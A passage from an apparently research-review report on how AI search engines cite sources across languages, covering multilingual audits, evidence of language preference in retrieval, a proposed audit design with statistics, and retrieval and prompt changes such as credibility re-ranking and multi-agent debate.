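| Japanese | 77.3% | 78.4% |
| Spanish | 11.3% | 46.2% |
| Ukrainian | 31.1% | 42.6% |
| Twi | 2.5% | 37.6% |
| Hindi | 11.8% | 35.9% |
| Nepali | 3.9% | 24.9% |

Both counts use the page's address, not its text. A Mexican health site ending in .com, with no language code, would count as unsuitable for a Spanish speaker. Conversely, a page can be in the right language but meant for someone else. Spanish questions most often led to Spanish pages on US government sites, such as MedlinePlus, and many Ukrainian questions led to pages that foreign governments had written for refugees. All the annotators were in the United States, which the products could detect from their internet connections, so a user in Mexico City might see more local pages.

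The three translated questions asked how doctors diagnose depression, what crisis resources exist for suicidal thoughts, and which sources of mental health information are most trustworthy. Experts don't disagree much about the first two. Whether a crisis line serves the caller's country, for example, is a matter of fact. The wording may also have affected the results, because the Spanish crisis question is ungrammatical and has "ideales suicidios" where a Spanish speaker would write "ideas suicidas". The audit is good evidence that people who ask in other languages get fewer and less suitable sources, but it can't show whether they also get a more lopsided account of a scientific dispute.

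### Chinese questions on Chinese engines

People who search in another language may also use a different engine. For *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 614 questions to Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen in June and July 2026. They used each service's website and mobile app, repeated every question three times, and analysed 160,860 citations. Their institute shares its name with Aidso, the monitoring tool that collected the answers, and much of the study is about brand visibility.

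News sites received 28.8% of the citations, industry portals 24.1%, social media and independent writers 16.4%, company sites 12.9% and government sites 4.5%. The government share was higher for law (14.7%) and healthcare (8.2%). The study has no category for journals or universities, so it doesn't measure how often these engines cite research.

#### What gets from a cited page into the answer

Zhen and colleagues saw only the pages that the engines had cited, so they couldn't test why an engine picks one page over another. They instead measured how often brands named in the cited pages also appeared in the answer, and found that 8.3% did. The best predictor of whether a brand appeared was the number of cited pages that named it. Brands named on one page appeared in the answer 2.1% of the time, and brands named on at least 11 pages appeared 59.9% of the time. This pattern held for rare and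 common brands alike. A score for how well a website does in ordinary search was a weaker predictor.

If claims behave like brands, a claim that many pages repeat is much more likely to appear in the answer, even if those pages aren't independent. That would fit the experiments in which models treated copies as confirmation. But the comparison is loose, since a brand may appear on 11 pages simply because it is the obvious answer to the question.

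Another predictor, the similarity between the page and the answer, is partly circular. A language model scored it after the engine had written the answer, so a page the engine had drawn on would naturally score well.

#### How quickly the cited pages age

To describe the age of the cited pages, the researchers fitted an exponential curve:

$$N(d)\propto e^{-\lambda d},\qquad t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

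Here $N(d)$ is the relative number of cited pages that are $d$ days old, $\lambda$ is the rate of decline, and $t_{1/2}$ is the half-life, or the number of days it takes the count to halve. The half-life was about 39 days for questions on fast-changing subjects and 68 days for those on slow-changing ones. For fast-changing subjects, the curve implies an eighth as many cited pages that are 117 days old (three half-lives) as new ones.

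These half-lives are only a rough summary. If page ages followed the curve exactly, the median age would equal the half-life, but the reported medians are 18 days for fast-changing subjects and 101 days for slow-changing ones. More than a third of the citations had no usable date. The figures also don't prove that the engines favor new pages, since there may just have been more new pages to find.

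An AI search engine that strongly favoured new pages would cite worse sources on some technical questions. For example, the 2023 assessments of aspartame were still essential reading in 2026, but such an engine would tend to cite the latest articles about them instead.

#### The app and the website

The same service often cited different sources in its app and on its website. The average Jaccard similarity between the sites cited in each was 0.51 for DeepSeek, 0.51 for Doubao, 0.30 for Yuanbao and 0.19 for Qwen. Qwen's average for exact pages was 0.01, and its app and website cited no page in common on 64.2% of questions. Zhen and colleagues pooled the three repeats before comparing, which reduces the effect of chance, but they don't report how much two rounds on the same app would differ. Chance is unlikely to account for Qwen's result.

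Ownership also seems to affect which sources are cited. Doubao's app took 28.6% of its citations from a single website, which the researchers link to the video platform Douyin. ByteDance owns both Doubao and Douyin. Similarly, Tang and colleagues found that Wenxin cited Baijiahao, a platform that Baidu owns along with Wenxin.

### Three explanations for the gap

Suppose someone asks in Hindi whether a pesticide is safe and gets only English links. The engine may have translated the question and searched only in English. It may have found pages in both languages and selected only the English ones. Or there may have been little good material in Hindi. The list of links would look the same in each case, but the remedies would differ.

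#### Searching in English

Jiang and colleagues recorded ChatGPT's searches and found that, in two settings, it searched only in English in at least two-thirds of the runs on Chinese questions. This is the most direct evidence that engines search in a language other than the question's. Other studies have to infer the search language from the citations.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. They wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from each day's stories on six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The chatbots answered 79% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89% to 91% in each of the other languages. On Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet or other website, though it made up only 3.1% of citations.

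One question was about what share of the world's merchant seafarers are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language sources gave 10% to 12%, and models answered with the English figure. Their answer matched the page they had found, so a citation check would have passed it.

Suzgun and colleagues think the engines used English sources for Hindi questions, but they didn't see the searches. A shortage of pages could produce the same pattern. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site, and three of the six models cited it in at most 0.2% of answers. Their answers had to come from another outlet with the same details, and there may not have been one for an incident in an Indian village. The Hindi questions also dealt more with local news, which explains part of the gap. Results for the other four languages were within 2.4 percentage points of English, so the gap isn't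 a general penalty for languages other than English.

In the mental health audit, a Hindi question about diagnosing depression brought up Broadway tickets for *Hamilton*. The likely link is the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, a standard questionnaire.

#### Favouring a language among the pages found

A test for language preference has to keep the content the same and change only the language. *Faux Polyglot* (Sharma, Murray and Xiao, 2024) did this with documents about a fictional festival and war, translated into English, Hindi, German, Arabic and Chinese. Eight retrieval models, which rank documents by how close they are in meaning to a question, preferred documents in the question's own language 68% of the time.

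Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, measured the preference by translating documents after a search and ranking them again. If language made no difference, translation shouldn't help a document. Their score for a question is

$$\text{MLRS}_q=100\times\frac{\sum_d\max(r_d-r'_d,\,0)}{\sum_d(r_d-1)}$$

where $r_d$ is a document's rank before translation and $r'_d$ its rank afterwards. Suppose translation moves one document from fifth place to second and leaves another in ninth. The first gains three places, and the most the two could have gained is 4 + 8 = 12, so the score is 25.

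For English questions, the main retrieval model scored 56 when the documents were translated into English and 33 to 37 when they were translated into other languages. For French questions, it scored 47 with English translations and 43 with French ones, so English had an advantage even over the language of the question. Only the differences between scores are informative, because the score ignores documents that fall in the ranking and random reshuffling would therefore also raise it. Translation quality matters too. For Korean questions, English translations scored about two points higher than Korean ones in the main test, but Korean translations scored about five points higher when GPT-4o-mini translated the documents for a sample of 100 questions.

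A model can also favour sources in the question's language when it writes the answer. Sharma and colleagues gave models two conflicting sets of documents, each in a different language. On average, 42% of answers followed the set in the question's language and 30% followed the other. Only 9% used information from both, which is a serious weakness when the question is contested. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

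Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, ran a more controlled test on six models with downloadable weights. Each model read several documents and a sentence that one of them supported, and had to identify that document by number. When the researchers translated only the supporting document and left the others in English, the models became less likely to choose it, by an average of 8 percentage points for Spanish, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. When the question was in another language, the models usually favored documents in that language.

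In a further test, each model had one relevant document and one irrelevant document on a related topic. Translating the relevant document from English into another language made the models more likely to cite the irrelevant English one. Ki and colleagues call this a preference for English, but weak comprehension of Swahili, for example, could also make a model miss good evidence in that language, which would be just as bad for the reader.

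The direction of the preference varies by language. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, built BordIRlines, a set of 720 questions about 251 disputed territories in 49 languages, with ten Wikipedia passages for each question. When the search covered all the languages relevant to a dispute, Korean passages made up 54.7% of those retrieved for Korean questions but only 28.5% of those GPT-4o cited. For questions in traditional Chinese, passages in that language made up 34.1% of those retrieved but 44.9% of those cited. For English questions, almost all the passages retrieved and cited were in English.

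#### Too little to find

Nguyen and colleagues think the sources available in each language explain most of the pattern in their table. Japan has many health institutions with pages in Japanese, while much of the Spanish and Ukrainian material came from foreign governments. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure availability.

An engine's sources depend on which pages are in the index it searches, and that index can hold far fewer pages in a given language than the web does. In the shopping study by Mahe Chen and colleagues, more than three-quarters of Google's sources for Chinese questions were in English. Yet Chinese writing about phones and laptops is plentiful, and the Chinese engines found many Chinese pages.

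The translation experiments used the same documents in every language, so a shortage of sources in some languages can't explain the preferences in their results. But they tested simple retrieval models on small collections of text, not a live search engine. All three causes probably contribute, and nobody has measured how much each one adds to the gap in a commercial product.

### The best evidence or evidence the reader can use

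Suppose the strongest study of a pesticide is a paper in English, and the person asking reads only Hindi. If the engine links to the paper, she can't check the evidence. A Hindi news article about the study may leave out its limitations. The engine could explain the paper in Hindi, but then she has to trust the explanation, and models often misstate the pages they cite.

When two pages say the same thing, the one in the question's language is the better source. *MLAIRE* (2026) compared answers based on an English passage with answers based on a passage of the same meaning in the question's language. Models were more accurate, and more likely to reply in the right language, when the passage was in the question's language. Some preference for the reader's language is useful, but a language preference does harm when it outweighs relevance, as the preference for English did in the test by Ki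 and colleagues.

A page in a language the reader understands can also give the rules of the wrong country. The European Union uses JECFA's daily limit for aspartame of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while the US Food and Drug Administration's limit is 50. If an engine sent a reader in Madrid to a Spanish-language page of the US government, as the audited products often did for mental health, she could get a limit that doesn't apply in Spain. Neither figure is a mistake, since regulators can read the same studies and still choose different safety margins, and some want more proof than others before they restrict a product.

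An engine that reads only one language can miss evidence that people on the other side of a dispute take for granted, so it shouldn't cite only local pages. In BordIRlines, Li and colleagues measured how often a model gave the same answer when they asked about a territory in the languages of the different claimants. Giving GPT-4o-mini passages only in the language of the question lowered its score from 78.6 to 71.7. For Command-R, a model built to work with retrieved documents, such passages raised the score from 64.2 to 74.3, and passages in all the relevant languages raised it to 78.7. However, answers that agree across languages can still be wrong, and the passages came from Wikipedia, which is more even-handed than much of the web.

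The answer can change with the language of the question even when the sources are the same. One neutral English passage about the Spratly Islands, which several countries claim, came up for questions in every language. GPT-4o used it to support Vietnam's claim when asked in Vietnamese and China's claim when asked in Chinese.

The most useful answer to a contested technical question would probably link to the best evidence in any language, explain it in the reader's language, and add a page from the authority whose rules apply to the reader. If that authority disagrees with others, the answer should mention the disagreement. None of these studies tested what AI search engines do when regulators in two countries reach different conclusions.

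## How to measure source choice across languages

None of the audits described so far tested live AI search engines on contested technical questions in several languages. The following design would do that, and is meant to show whether people who ask in one language get less primary research than those who ask in another, and at which step the difference arises.

### Choosing and translating the questions

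Researchers should start from disagreements that experts have put in writing, such as two official assessments or two systematic reviews with conflicting conclusions. They should list the documents behind each disagreement before running any searches, so that nobody can pick questions because the engines' answers looked bad. The list also shows what an engine could have cited. A few settled questions are useful for comparison. If the cited sources differ just as much between languages on those, the difference probably has little to do with the disputes.

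DeepTRACE showed that leading questions tend to get one-sided answers, so the wording should be neutral. For example, "Does aspartame cause cancer at the amounts people usually consume?" is better than "Why is aspartame dangerous?"

For example, one translator puts each question into German, and a second, who hasn't seen the original, puts it back into English. If "safe" comes back as "certain", the German version probably used *sicher*, which can mean either. Back-translation won't catch an accurate sentence that no German speaker would type, so a third person should read the German without the English.

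Rewording a question in the same language can also change which sources an engine cites. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cites Grossman and colleagues' finding that small changes in wording altered the sources of AI Overviews more than those of ordinary search. The team should therefore write a second English version of some questions. If the two English versions differ in their sources as much as the English and German versions do, the difference between English and German may have little to do with language.

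### Separating language from location

People who ask in Turkish are often in Türkiye, so an audit can easily mistake an effect of location for an effect of language. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, varied the two separately, asking ChatGPT to recommend accounting software for freelancers six times for each combination of language and location.

When asked in Turkish from Istanbul, ChatGPT named the Turkish product Paraşüt in all six answers. When asked in Turkish from Berlin, it still answered in Turkish but named the German product Lexware in five answers and Paraşüt in one. When asked in English from Istanbul, it named no Turkish products. The language seemed to determine whether ChatGPT looked for local products, and the location seemed to determine which country counted as local.

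The answers on ChatGPT's website came without citations, so this evidence shows which products ChatGPT names but not which sources it uses. Żatuchin also runs a company that sells this kind of measurement. For project management software, neither language nor location led ChatGPT to name local products. Żatuchin suggests that the effect depends on whether a field has national rules, as accounting does. If so, the effect might also appear for questions about pesticides and food additives, but two kinds of software are too few to establish that.

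Asking every question in six languages from six countries would take six times as many answers as asking from one country. Researchers could collect fewer answers by asking everything from one country, then repeating perhaps ten of the questions in two languages from two countries.

### How often to repeat each question, and when

*Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) put 32 German-language consumer questions to four engines up to ten times each. Runs less than 24 hours apart had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the subject, about the same as runs on consecutive days.

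*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* recommends at least eight runs per question for tracking sources, because the standard error of its estimates then falls below 10 percentage points. That can't hold for every source. If a source appears in half of all answers, the standard error after eight independent runs is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/8}$, or 18 points. The paper also warns against treating eight runs as a universal standard and recommends repeating a question until the interval is narrow enough for the decision at hand.

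Deep research agents vary far more in the pages they cite from one run to the next. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026), ten reports written from the same prompt had a median similarity of just over 0.01 between the pages they cited. An audit of these systems can compare types of source, but comparing individual pages would be almost pointless.

The timing of the runs also matters. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* analyzed AI Overviews collected on six days, and the cited pages at first seemed to drift steadily apart. But allowing for an unusual first day reduced the apparent rate of drift by 66% for pages and 97% for websites. A team that collected its English answers on that day and its German answers on the next might have mistaken the difference for an effect of language. Ten runs are best spread over five days, with two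 runs a day and all the languages in random order. Comparing the two runs from the same day shows how much of the variation is chance.

### Recording candidate pages and missing citations

Where an engine exposes its candidate pages, the team should save them along with the citations, as Jiang and colleagues did for ChatGPT. Before comparing the two, it should check that the list includes more than the cited pages. If the answers always cite every page on the list, as those from Perplexity and Gemini did in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, the comparison can't reveal any preference. The team can test a list by asking a question that should bring up many pages but needs only a short answer. If the answer still cites every page on the list, the list probably contains only citations.

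Publishers can supply some of the missing information from their server logs, which record when an engine fetched a page. But the logs are available only from sites that agree to share them, some engines don't fetch pages while answering, and an engine may fetch a page without using it.

Missing citations can also distort a comparison. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) tested both engines with the same 500 queries in English and Chinese. Baidu produced an AI overview for only 20 of the English queries, so the paper excluded Baidu's English results from its analysis of sources. An audit should report how many answers lack citations in each language, then compare source types only on questions that have cited answers in both. For similarity scores, Schulte and colleagues excluded pairs of runs in which neither run had sources and gave a score of 0 when only one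 did.

### Labelling the pages

Each page needs two labels. The first is the type of publisher, such as one of the nine types Nguyen and colleagues used, and the second is whether the page itself is primary research. The type of publisher doesn't determine the second label, because journals also publish editorials and government agencies publish leaflets. Jiang and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 Instant's candidate lists contained an average of 132 different pages per question over 20 runs, so software has to do most of the labelling and people have to check a sample.

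The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pages on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. Suppose two people label 200 pages, each calls 40 of them primary research, and they agree on 176, so $p_o$ is 0.88. By chance, both would choose "primary research" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the pages and "something else" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so $p_e$ is 0.68. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.63. A classifier that never used the label "primary research" would agree with each person on 80% of the pages, but its kappa would be 0.

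Nguyen and colleagues had two people check 200 websites. Kappa was 0.88 between the two people, and 0.89 and 0.86 between the classifier and each person. Those scores are high, but a web address often reveals the type of organisation. Deciding whether a page is primary research requires reading it, so agreement on that label would probably be lower. The team should also calculate kappa for each language, since a classifier that works well in English may miss research in Hindi.

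### Tracing pages to the underlying study

For secondary pages, a researcher should note which studies or assessments support the main claim. If a page has no links, the researcher can often find the study from an author's name, a journal or the number of participants. Every study gets an identifier, and papers on the same trial or group of participants share one. Pages that can't be traced to a source get a separate label, and their share is worth reporting for each language.

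The team also needs a rule for when to stop tracing a page's sources. An official assessment may draw on hundreds of studies, and tracing it back to all of them would give almost any two pages on the subject some sources in common. Counting the assessment as an endpoint is simpler.

### Four measures

The share of primary research in language $\ell$ is

$$P_\ell=\frac{1}{|A_\ell|}\sum_{a\in A_\ell}\frac{r_a}{c_a}$$

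where $A_\ell$ is the set of answers with at least one citation, $c_a$ is the number of citations in answer $a$, and $r_a$ is the number of those that lead to primary research. Averaging over answers stops one answer with a hundred links from counting as much as ten ordinary ones. The team should also report how many answers cite any primary research at all, since one good link may be all a reader needs. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, makes a similar distinction for websites and calls the share of answers that cite a website its prevalence.

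The selection ratio compares the citations with the candidate pages:

$$R_\ell=\frac{P_\ell}{K_\ell}$$

Here $K_\ell$ is primary research's share of the candidate pages, averaged over the same answers. If all of an answer's citations come from the candidate list, a ratio of 0.5 means the engine was half as likely to cite a research page as the average candidate. A ratio of 1 means no preference.

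Concentration shows whether a few websites get most of the citations. Schulte and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every cited site gets equally many citations and approaches 1 when one site gets nearly all of them. They found an average of 0.715. This measure can mislead in languages with few sources. If Twi answers cite only two websites, equally often, the Gini coefficient is 0, although a reader could hardly have less choice. A better measure for this purpose is

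$$H_\ell=\sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is website $i$'s share of the citations. The two Twi websites give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and ten equally cited websites give 0.1. The inverse, $1/H_\ell$, is the equivalent number of equally cited websites, in this case 2 and 10.

The fourth measure is the Jaccard similarity between languages $\ell$ and $m$ on question $q$, counted by underlying study instead of by website:

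$$J_q(\ell,m)=\frac{|U_{q\ell}\cap U_{qm}|}{|U_{q\ell}\cup U_{qm}|}$$

$U_{q\ell}$ is the set of studies and assessments behind the pages cited in language $\ell$. Suppose an English answer about aspartame cites the French study of sweeteners and the WHO's joint press release on the IARC and JECFA assessments. A German answer cites a newspaper article about the French study, a government page about the two assessments, and a health site's article about a rat study. The answers share no websites, so the overlap is 0 if we count websites, as Mahe Chen and colleagues did. But they share three of the four studies and assessments, an overlap of 0.75.

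The baseline for the overlap between languages is the overlap between two runs in the same language. Both comparisons should use single runs. Merging all ten runs would give a study that appears in 20% of answers an 89% chance of being in the merged list ($1-0.8^{10}$), and would make the overlap look much higher than it is for any two readers.

### An invented example

Suppose a team asks 40 questions in 6 languages on 4 engines, with 10 runs each. That makes 40 × 6 × 4 × 10 = 9,600 answers. To keep things simple, suppose also that all four engines reveal their candidate pages, which real engines often don't. These are the invented results for two of the languages, with an alternative for comparison:

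| | Primary research among candidates | Primary research among citations | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 20% | 0.5 |
| German | 20% | 10% | 0.5 |
| German, alternative result | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |

Suppose German answers cite half as much primary research as English ones. If the engines favor other pages over research to the same degree in both languages, the gap must arise before they select sources. The developers would then have to look at how the engines rewrite German questions, which languages they search in, and what their indexes contain. If the searches instead find as much research in German as in English, the gap arises when the engines choose what to cite.

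A faulty classifier could produce the main result by itself. Suppose the true shares in German are the same as in English, 40% and 20%, but the classifier misses half of the research in German. The team would then measure 20% and 10%, with a selection ratio of 0.5, and report a gap that doesn't exist. The team therefore has to calculate kappa separately for each language.

### Why 9,600 answers are not 9,600 observations

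The 240 answers to one question are related. If a subject has little published research, most of its answers will cite little research, whatever the language or engine. The design effect shows how much precision this costs:

$$\text{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of answers, $m$ is the number of answers per question, and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With $m=240$ and a hypothetical correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 239 × 0.3 = 72.7. The 9,600 answers therefore estimate the overall share of primary research about as precisely as 132 independent answers would.

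Doubling the number of runs would raise this only to about 133, while doubling the number of questions would raise it to 264. The formula is a simplification because two answers from the same engine in the same language are usually more alike than two answers to the same question from different engines.

The comparison between languages is less affected, because each question is asked in both. For each question, the team can subtract the average for the English answers from the average for the German ones, then treat the 40 differences as its observations. If the mean difference is −10 percentage points and the standard deviation of the differences is 25 points, the standard error is $25/\sqrt{40}$, or about 4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −18 to −2, so the data support a gap but leave its size very uncertain.

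Another method is the bootstrap, in which software draws many new samples from the data, with repeats, and recalculates the result each time. The software should resample days as well as questions, because an update to an engine affects every question on the same day. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* simulated intervals that were built by resampling only questions and were supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time. They contained it 76% of the time with 25 questions and only 16% with 1,600, because adding questions narrowed the intervals without removing the error from unusual days. Five days are too few to estimate this error well, so a longer collection period would be better if the budget allows it.

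A comparison of two websites' citation shares should report a confidence interval for the difference between them. Sielinski compares two websites that received 9.5% and 6.0% of the citations, and concludes from their overlapping intervals that the data are insufficient to tell which is cited more often. But two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant.

Six languages make 15 pairs, or 60 comparisons across four engines. If language made no difference, about three of these would still look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The team should name its main comparisons in advance and correct the others for multiple comparisons.

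### Testing the product or the API

An API is cheaper to query and lets researchers specify a model, but people use the chatbot product. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested how much the difference between the two matters. They took 401 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge. They put each question to ChatGPT's website and OpenAI's API, with and without search, three times in each of the four setups. All 4,812 responses came from GPT-5.3 Instant or its API version.

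The table shows the citation results with search switched on.

| | BBQ | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Website answers with a citation | 46.8% | 60.6% |
| API answers with a citation | 32.2% | 73.9% |
| Cited pages that both used | 4% | 4% |
| Cited websites that both used | 7% | 7% |

The website cited sources more often on one test and the API did on the other, so no simple correction would turn API results into product results. The low overlap is harder to interpret. Part of the difference must be chance, but Encarnación and colleagues don't report how many pages two sets of runs on the same interface would share, so the size of that part is unknown. They did make that comparison for the answers, which differed more often between the website and the API than between repeated runs on either one. They didn't assess source quality, and few multiple-choice questions about bias or safety resemble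 a dispute in toxicology.

How closely the API matches the product also depends on the company. In the mental health audit by Nguyen and colleagues, the shares of source types differed by an average of 1.1 percentage points between Perplexity and its API, 4.0 points between AI Overviews and Google's API, and 10.6 points between ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. Government sites made up 26.4% of ChatGPT's English citations but 70.6% of those from gpt-5.4-mini, the OpenAI model in the API test. The researchers couldn't tell which model ChatGPT's free version used, so the gap may partly reflect different models.

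The choice of interface can change the comparison between languages. The share of citations that suited the reader's language was higher through the APIs for Spanish (65.5% against 46.2%) and Ukrainian (65.1% against 42.6%), but lower for Nepali (14.8% against 24.9%).

An audit of what people see should therefore use the product. The API is more useful for follow-up experiments where control over the model and its input matters more than realism. One such experiment would give a model the same candidate pages in two languages. The team could also run a few questions through both the product and the API to check whether the API is good enough for a larger study.

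### What an audit can't show

An audit of this kind can show where a gap is, but not what caused an engine's choices. In the invented example, the audit couldn't show whether the German searches missed papers or there were few to find. During the audit, an engine may also change how it rewrites questions, which looks the same from outside as a change in how it picks sources. To identify a cause, researchers have to change one thing and keep the rest fixed, for example by swapping the positions of two pages.

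The audit also can't show what users believe after reading an answer. Most people don't open the links, so the wording of an answer may affect them more than its sources do. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different answers and ask them about the subject before and after they read.

The share of citations that go to primary research also can't show which side of a dispute is right. An answer could score well by citing only primary research, yet include only studies that favour one side. Checking the answer against the team's original list of documents would reveal the omission, but specialists would still have to judge which of those documents has the better evidence.

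## Changes to retrieval and instructions

A developer can change which sources an AI search engine cites without retraining the model. The easiest way is to add a few sentences to the instructions the model receives. The other options change what the search returns, how it ranks the results, or how much of each page the model reads.

### Telling the model which sources to prefer

*How we built our multi-agent research system*, an Anthropic engineering post from June 2025, describes Claude's deep research agent. A lead model plans the work and divides it among other models, which search at the same time. People testing early versions noticed that the agents consistently chose content farms (sites that mass-produce articles to rank in search engines) over better sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic added rules of thumb about source quality to the prompts,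 which it says "helped resolve this issue".

The post has no before-and-after figures, so we don't know how much the rules helped. Anthropic had a way to measure this, since it used a language model to grade the system's answers partly on whether the agent had used primary sources over lower-quality secondary ones. But the first test set had only about 20 questions, which is enough to reveal a large improvement but not a small one.

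Anthropic also released some of the prompts, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog. The subagents' prompt lists warning signs such as news aggregators standing in for original sources, unnamed sources, marketing language and cherry-picked data. Subagents have to report these problems to the lead model instead of passing the claims on as facts. Under the same prompt, they could not use a tool for rating source quality because it was broken, so they had to rely on the written rules.

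OpenAI publishes more specific rules. When someone uses deep research in ChatGPT, a smaller model first rewrites the request into a detailed brief. The API skips this step, so OpenAI gives developers sample instructions for doing it themselves. They include these preferences:

- For scientific questions, link to the original paper instead of a survey paper or a secondary summary.
- For products and travel, link to official or manufacturers' sites instead of aggregators and "SEO-heavy blogs".
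- For a question in a particular language, prioritise sources in that language.

All three can backfire on a contested technical question. The first could let a single study displace a systematic review that weighs it against twenty others. The second could send a question about whether a weedkiller is safe to the manufacturer's website if the model treats it as a product question. The third could send a Hindi speaker to a news article when the only full assessment is in English. For disputes, a better rule would be to look first for official assessments and systematic reviews, and then for the main studies they disagree on.

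OpenAI reports no tests of these rules, and ChatGPT's own instructions may differ from the sample. Claude's instructions are also partly hidden. In a conversation that Willison published, Claude said its guidelines for web search and citations were not in the system prompt that Anthropic makes public, though a model's account of its own instructions isn't always reliable.

Adding a rule costs almost nothing per answer, but a long list of rules may make the model worse at its task. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests. Searching is a different task, so the figure may not apply. A rule's wording also matters. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, telling models not to favour any news outlet had little effect.

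Developers therefore need to test their rules. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends checking that the sources an agent consulted are authoritative, not just the first ones it found. It also warns that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization", so a test should include cases where the behaviour being tested would be wrong. For example, a test of a rule that favours research papers needs some questions that a paper can't answer well, such as what the current legal limit for a pesticide is.

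### Searching for each side

An engine could run separate searches for evidence that aspartame causes cancer and evidence that it is safe. Wan and colleagues built ConflictingQA this way, so such searches can find real pages on both sides. Retrieving both sides may also limit the effect of repetition, since Naphade found that repeated passages had less influence on models that had already seen a passage from each side.

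Searching once for each side of a question can create false balance. A search for evidence that vaccines cause autism will find pages that make that claim, however weak their evidence is. A third search, for systematic reviews and official assessments, would help the model give each side appropriate weight.

Extra searching also takes more time and money. Anthropic found that its multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an ordinary chat. OpenAI says its deep research models can take tens of minutes to respond.

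#### Having models debate the documents

The model still has to deal with disagreements among the pages it retrieves. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called MADAM-RAG. Each document goes to a separate agent, which answers the question from that document alone. Another model, the aggregator, combines the answers and explains its reasoning. The agents then see the result and defend or revise their answers, and the process repeats for several rounds.

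The method raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by up to 15.8 percentage points over standard methods on a test of rejecting false information. It also did better on questions with several correct answers, such as those about a name that different people share. Reading documents separately is a sensible precaution, because Hirsch and colleagues found that models made far fewer errors when they summarised one document at a time.

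MADAM-RAG performed poorly when one side had many more documents than the other, which is a serious weakness for disputes on the open web. If a GEO firm publishes ten versions of an article, ten agents will argue for it. An engine would have to remove the copies first, and reworded copies are hard to detect. The tests also used questions with short factual answers, but the right answer to a technical dispute is often a description of the evidence.

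Debate also takes more computation. With ten documents and three rounds, the agents produce 30 answers and the aggregator produces 3, while an ordinary engine could write just one answer.

### Ranking by credibility as well as relevance

A search tool could add a credibility score to its usual measure of relevance:

$$s=(1-\lambda)\,r+\lambda\,c$$

Here $r$ is the page's relevance and $c$ is its credibility, both from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to credibility. The table applies the formula to six candidate pages for the question "Does aspartame cause cancer?" All the scores are invented.

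| Candidate page | Relevance | Credibility | Score with λ = 0.5 | Score with λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health website | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.51 |
| Sweetener trade association | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Newspaper | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| WHO joint press release | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.825 | 0.90 |
| French study of sweeteners | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Regulator's page on another sweetener | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.625 | 0.82 |

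Suppose the model reads only the top three pages. If the tool ranks by relevance alone, the model reads the health website, the trade association and the newspaper. If relevance and credibility have equal weight, it reads the press release, the French study and the newspaper. If credibility has a weight of 0.8, the regulator's page replaces the newspaper, although that page is about a different sweetener.

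The weight can therefore determine what the reader sees. The French study ranks above the health website when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.41, and there is no obvious reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.4. Developers could choose the weight by testing different values on questions for which specialists have already listed the best sources.

Re-ranking probably helps mostly by changing which pages the model reads, since Selvam and Ghosh found that a page's position within the list had little effect. It can't add a paper that the search never returned.

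#### Where the credibility score comes from

Rating whole websites takes little work, but Grossman and colleagues could find ratings for only about half the sources in their test on politicians. A single rating also covers everything a website publishes, from its own investigations to articles that mostly quote an industry. Scoring each page by its evidence would be better, but a person, or more likely another model, would have to read each page first.

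Credibility scores can help when they are accurate. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used them to reduce the influence of less credible documents on a model's internal calculations, without retraining it. With false documents mixed into the input, this improved the performance of three fairly small models by more than 20%. But the test used trivia questions, where it is clear which documents are false. On a contested technical question, somebody would have to judge the dispute to assign the scores.

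#### Showing the reasons for a score

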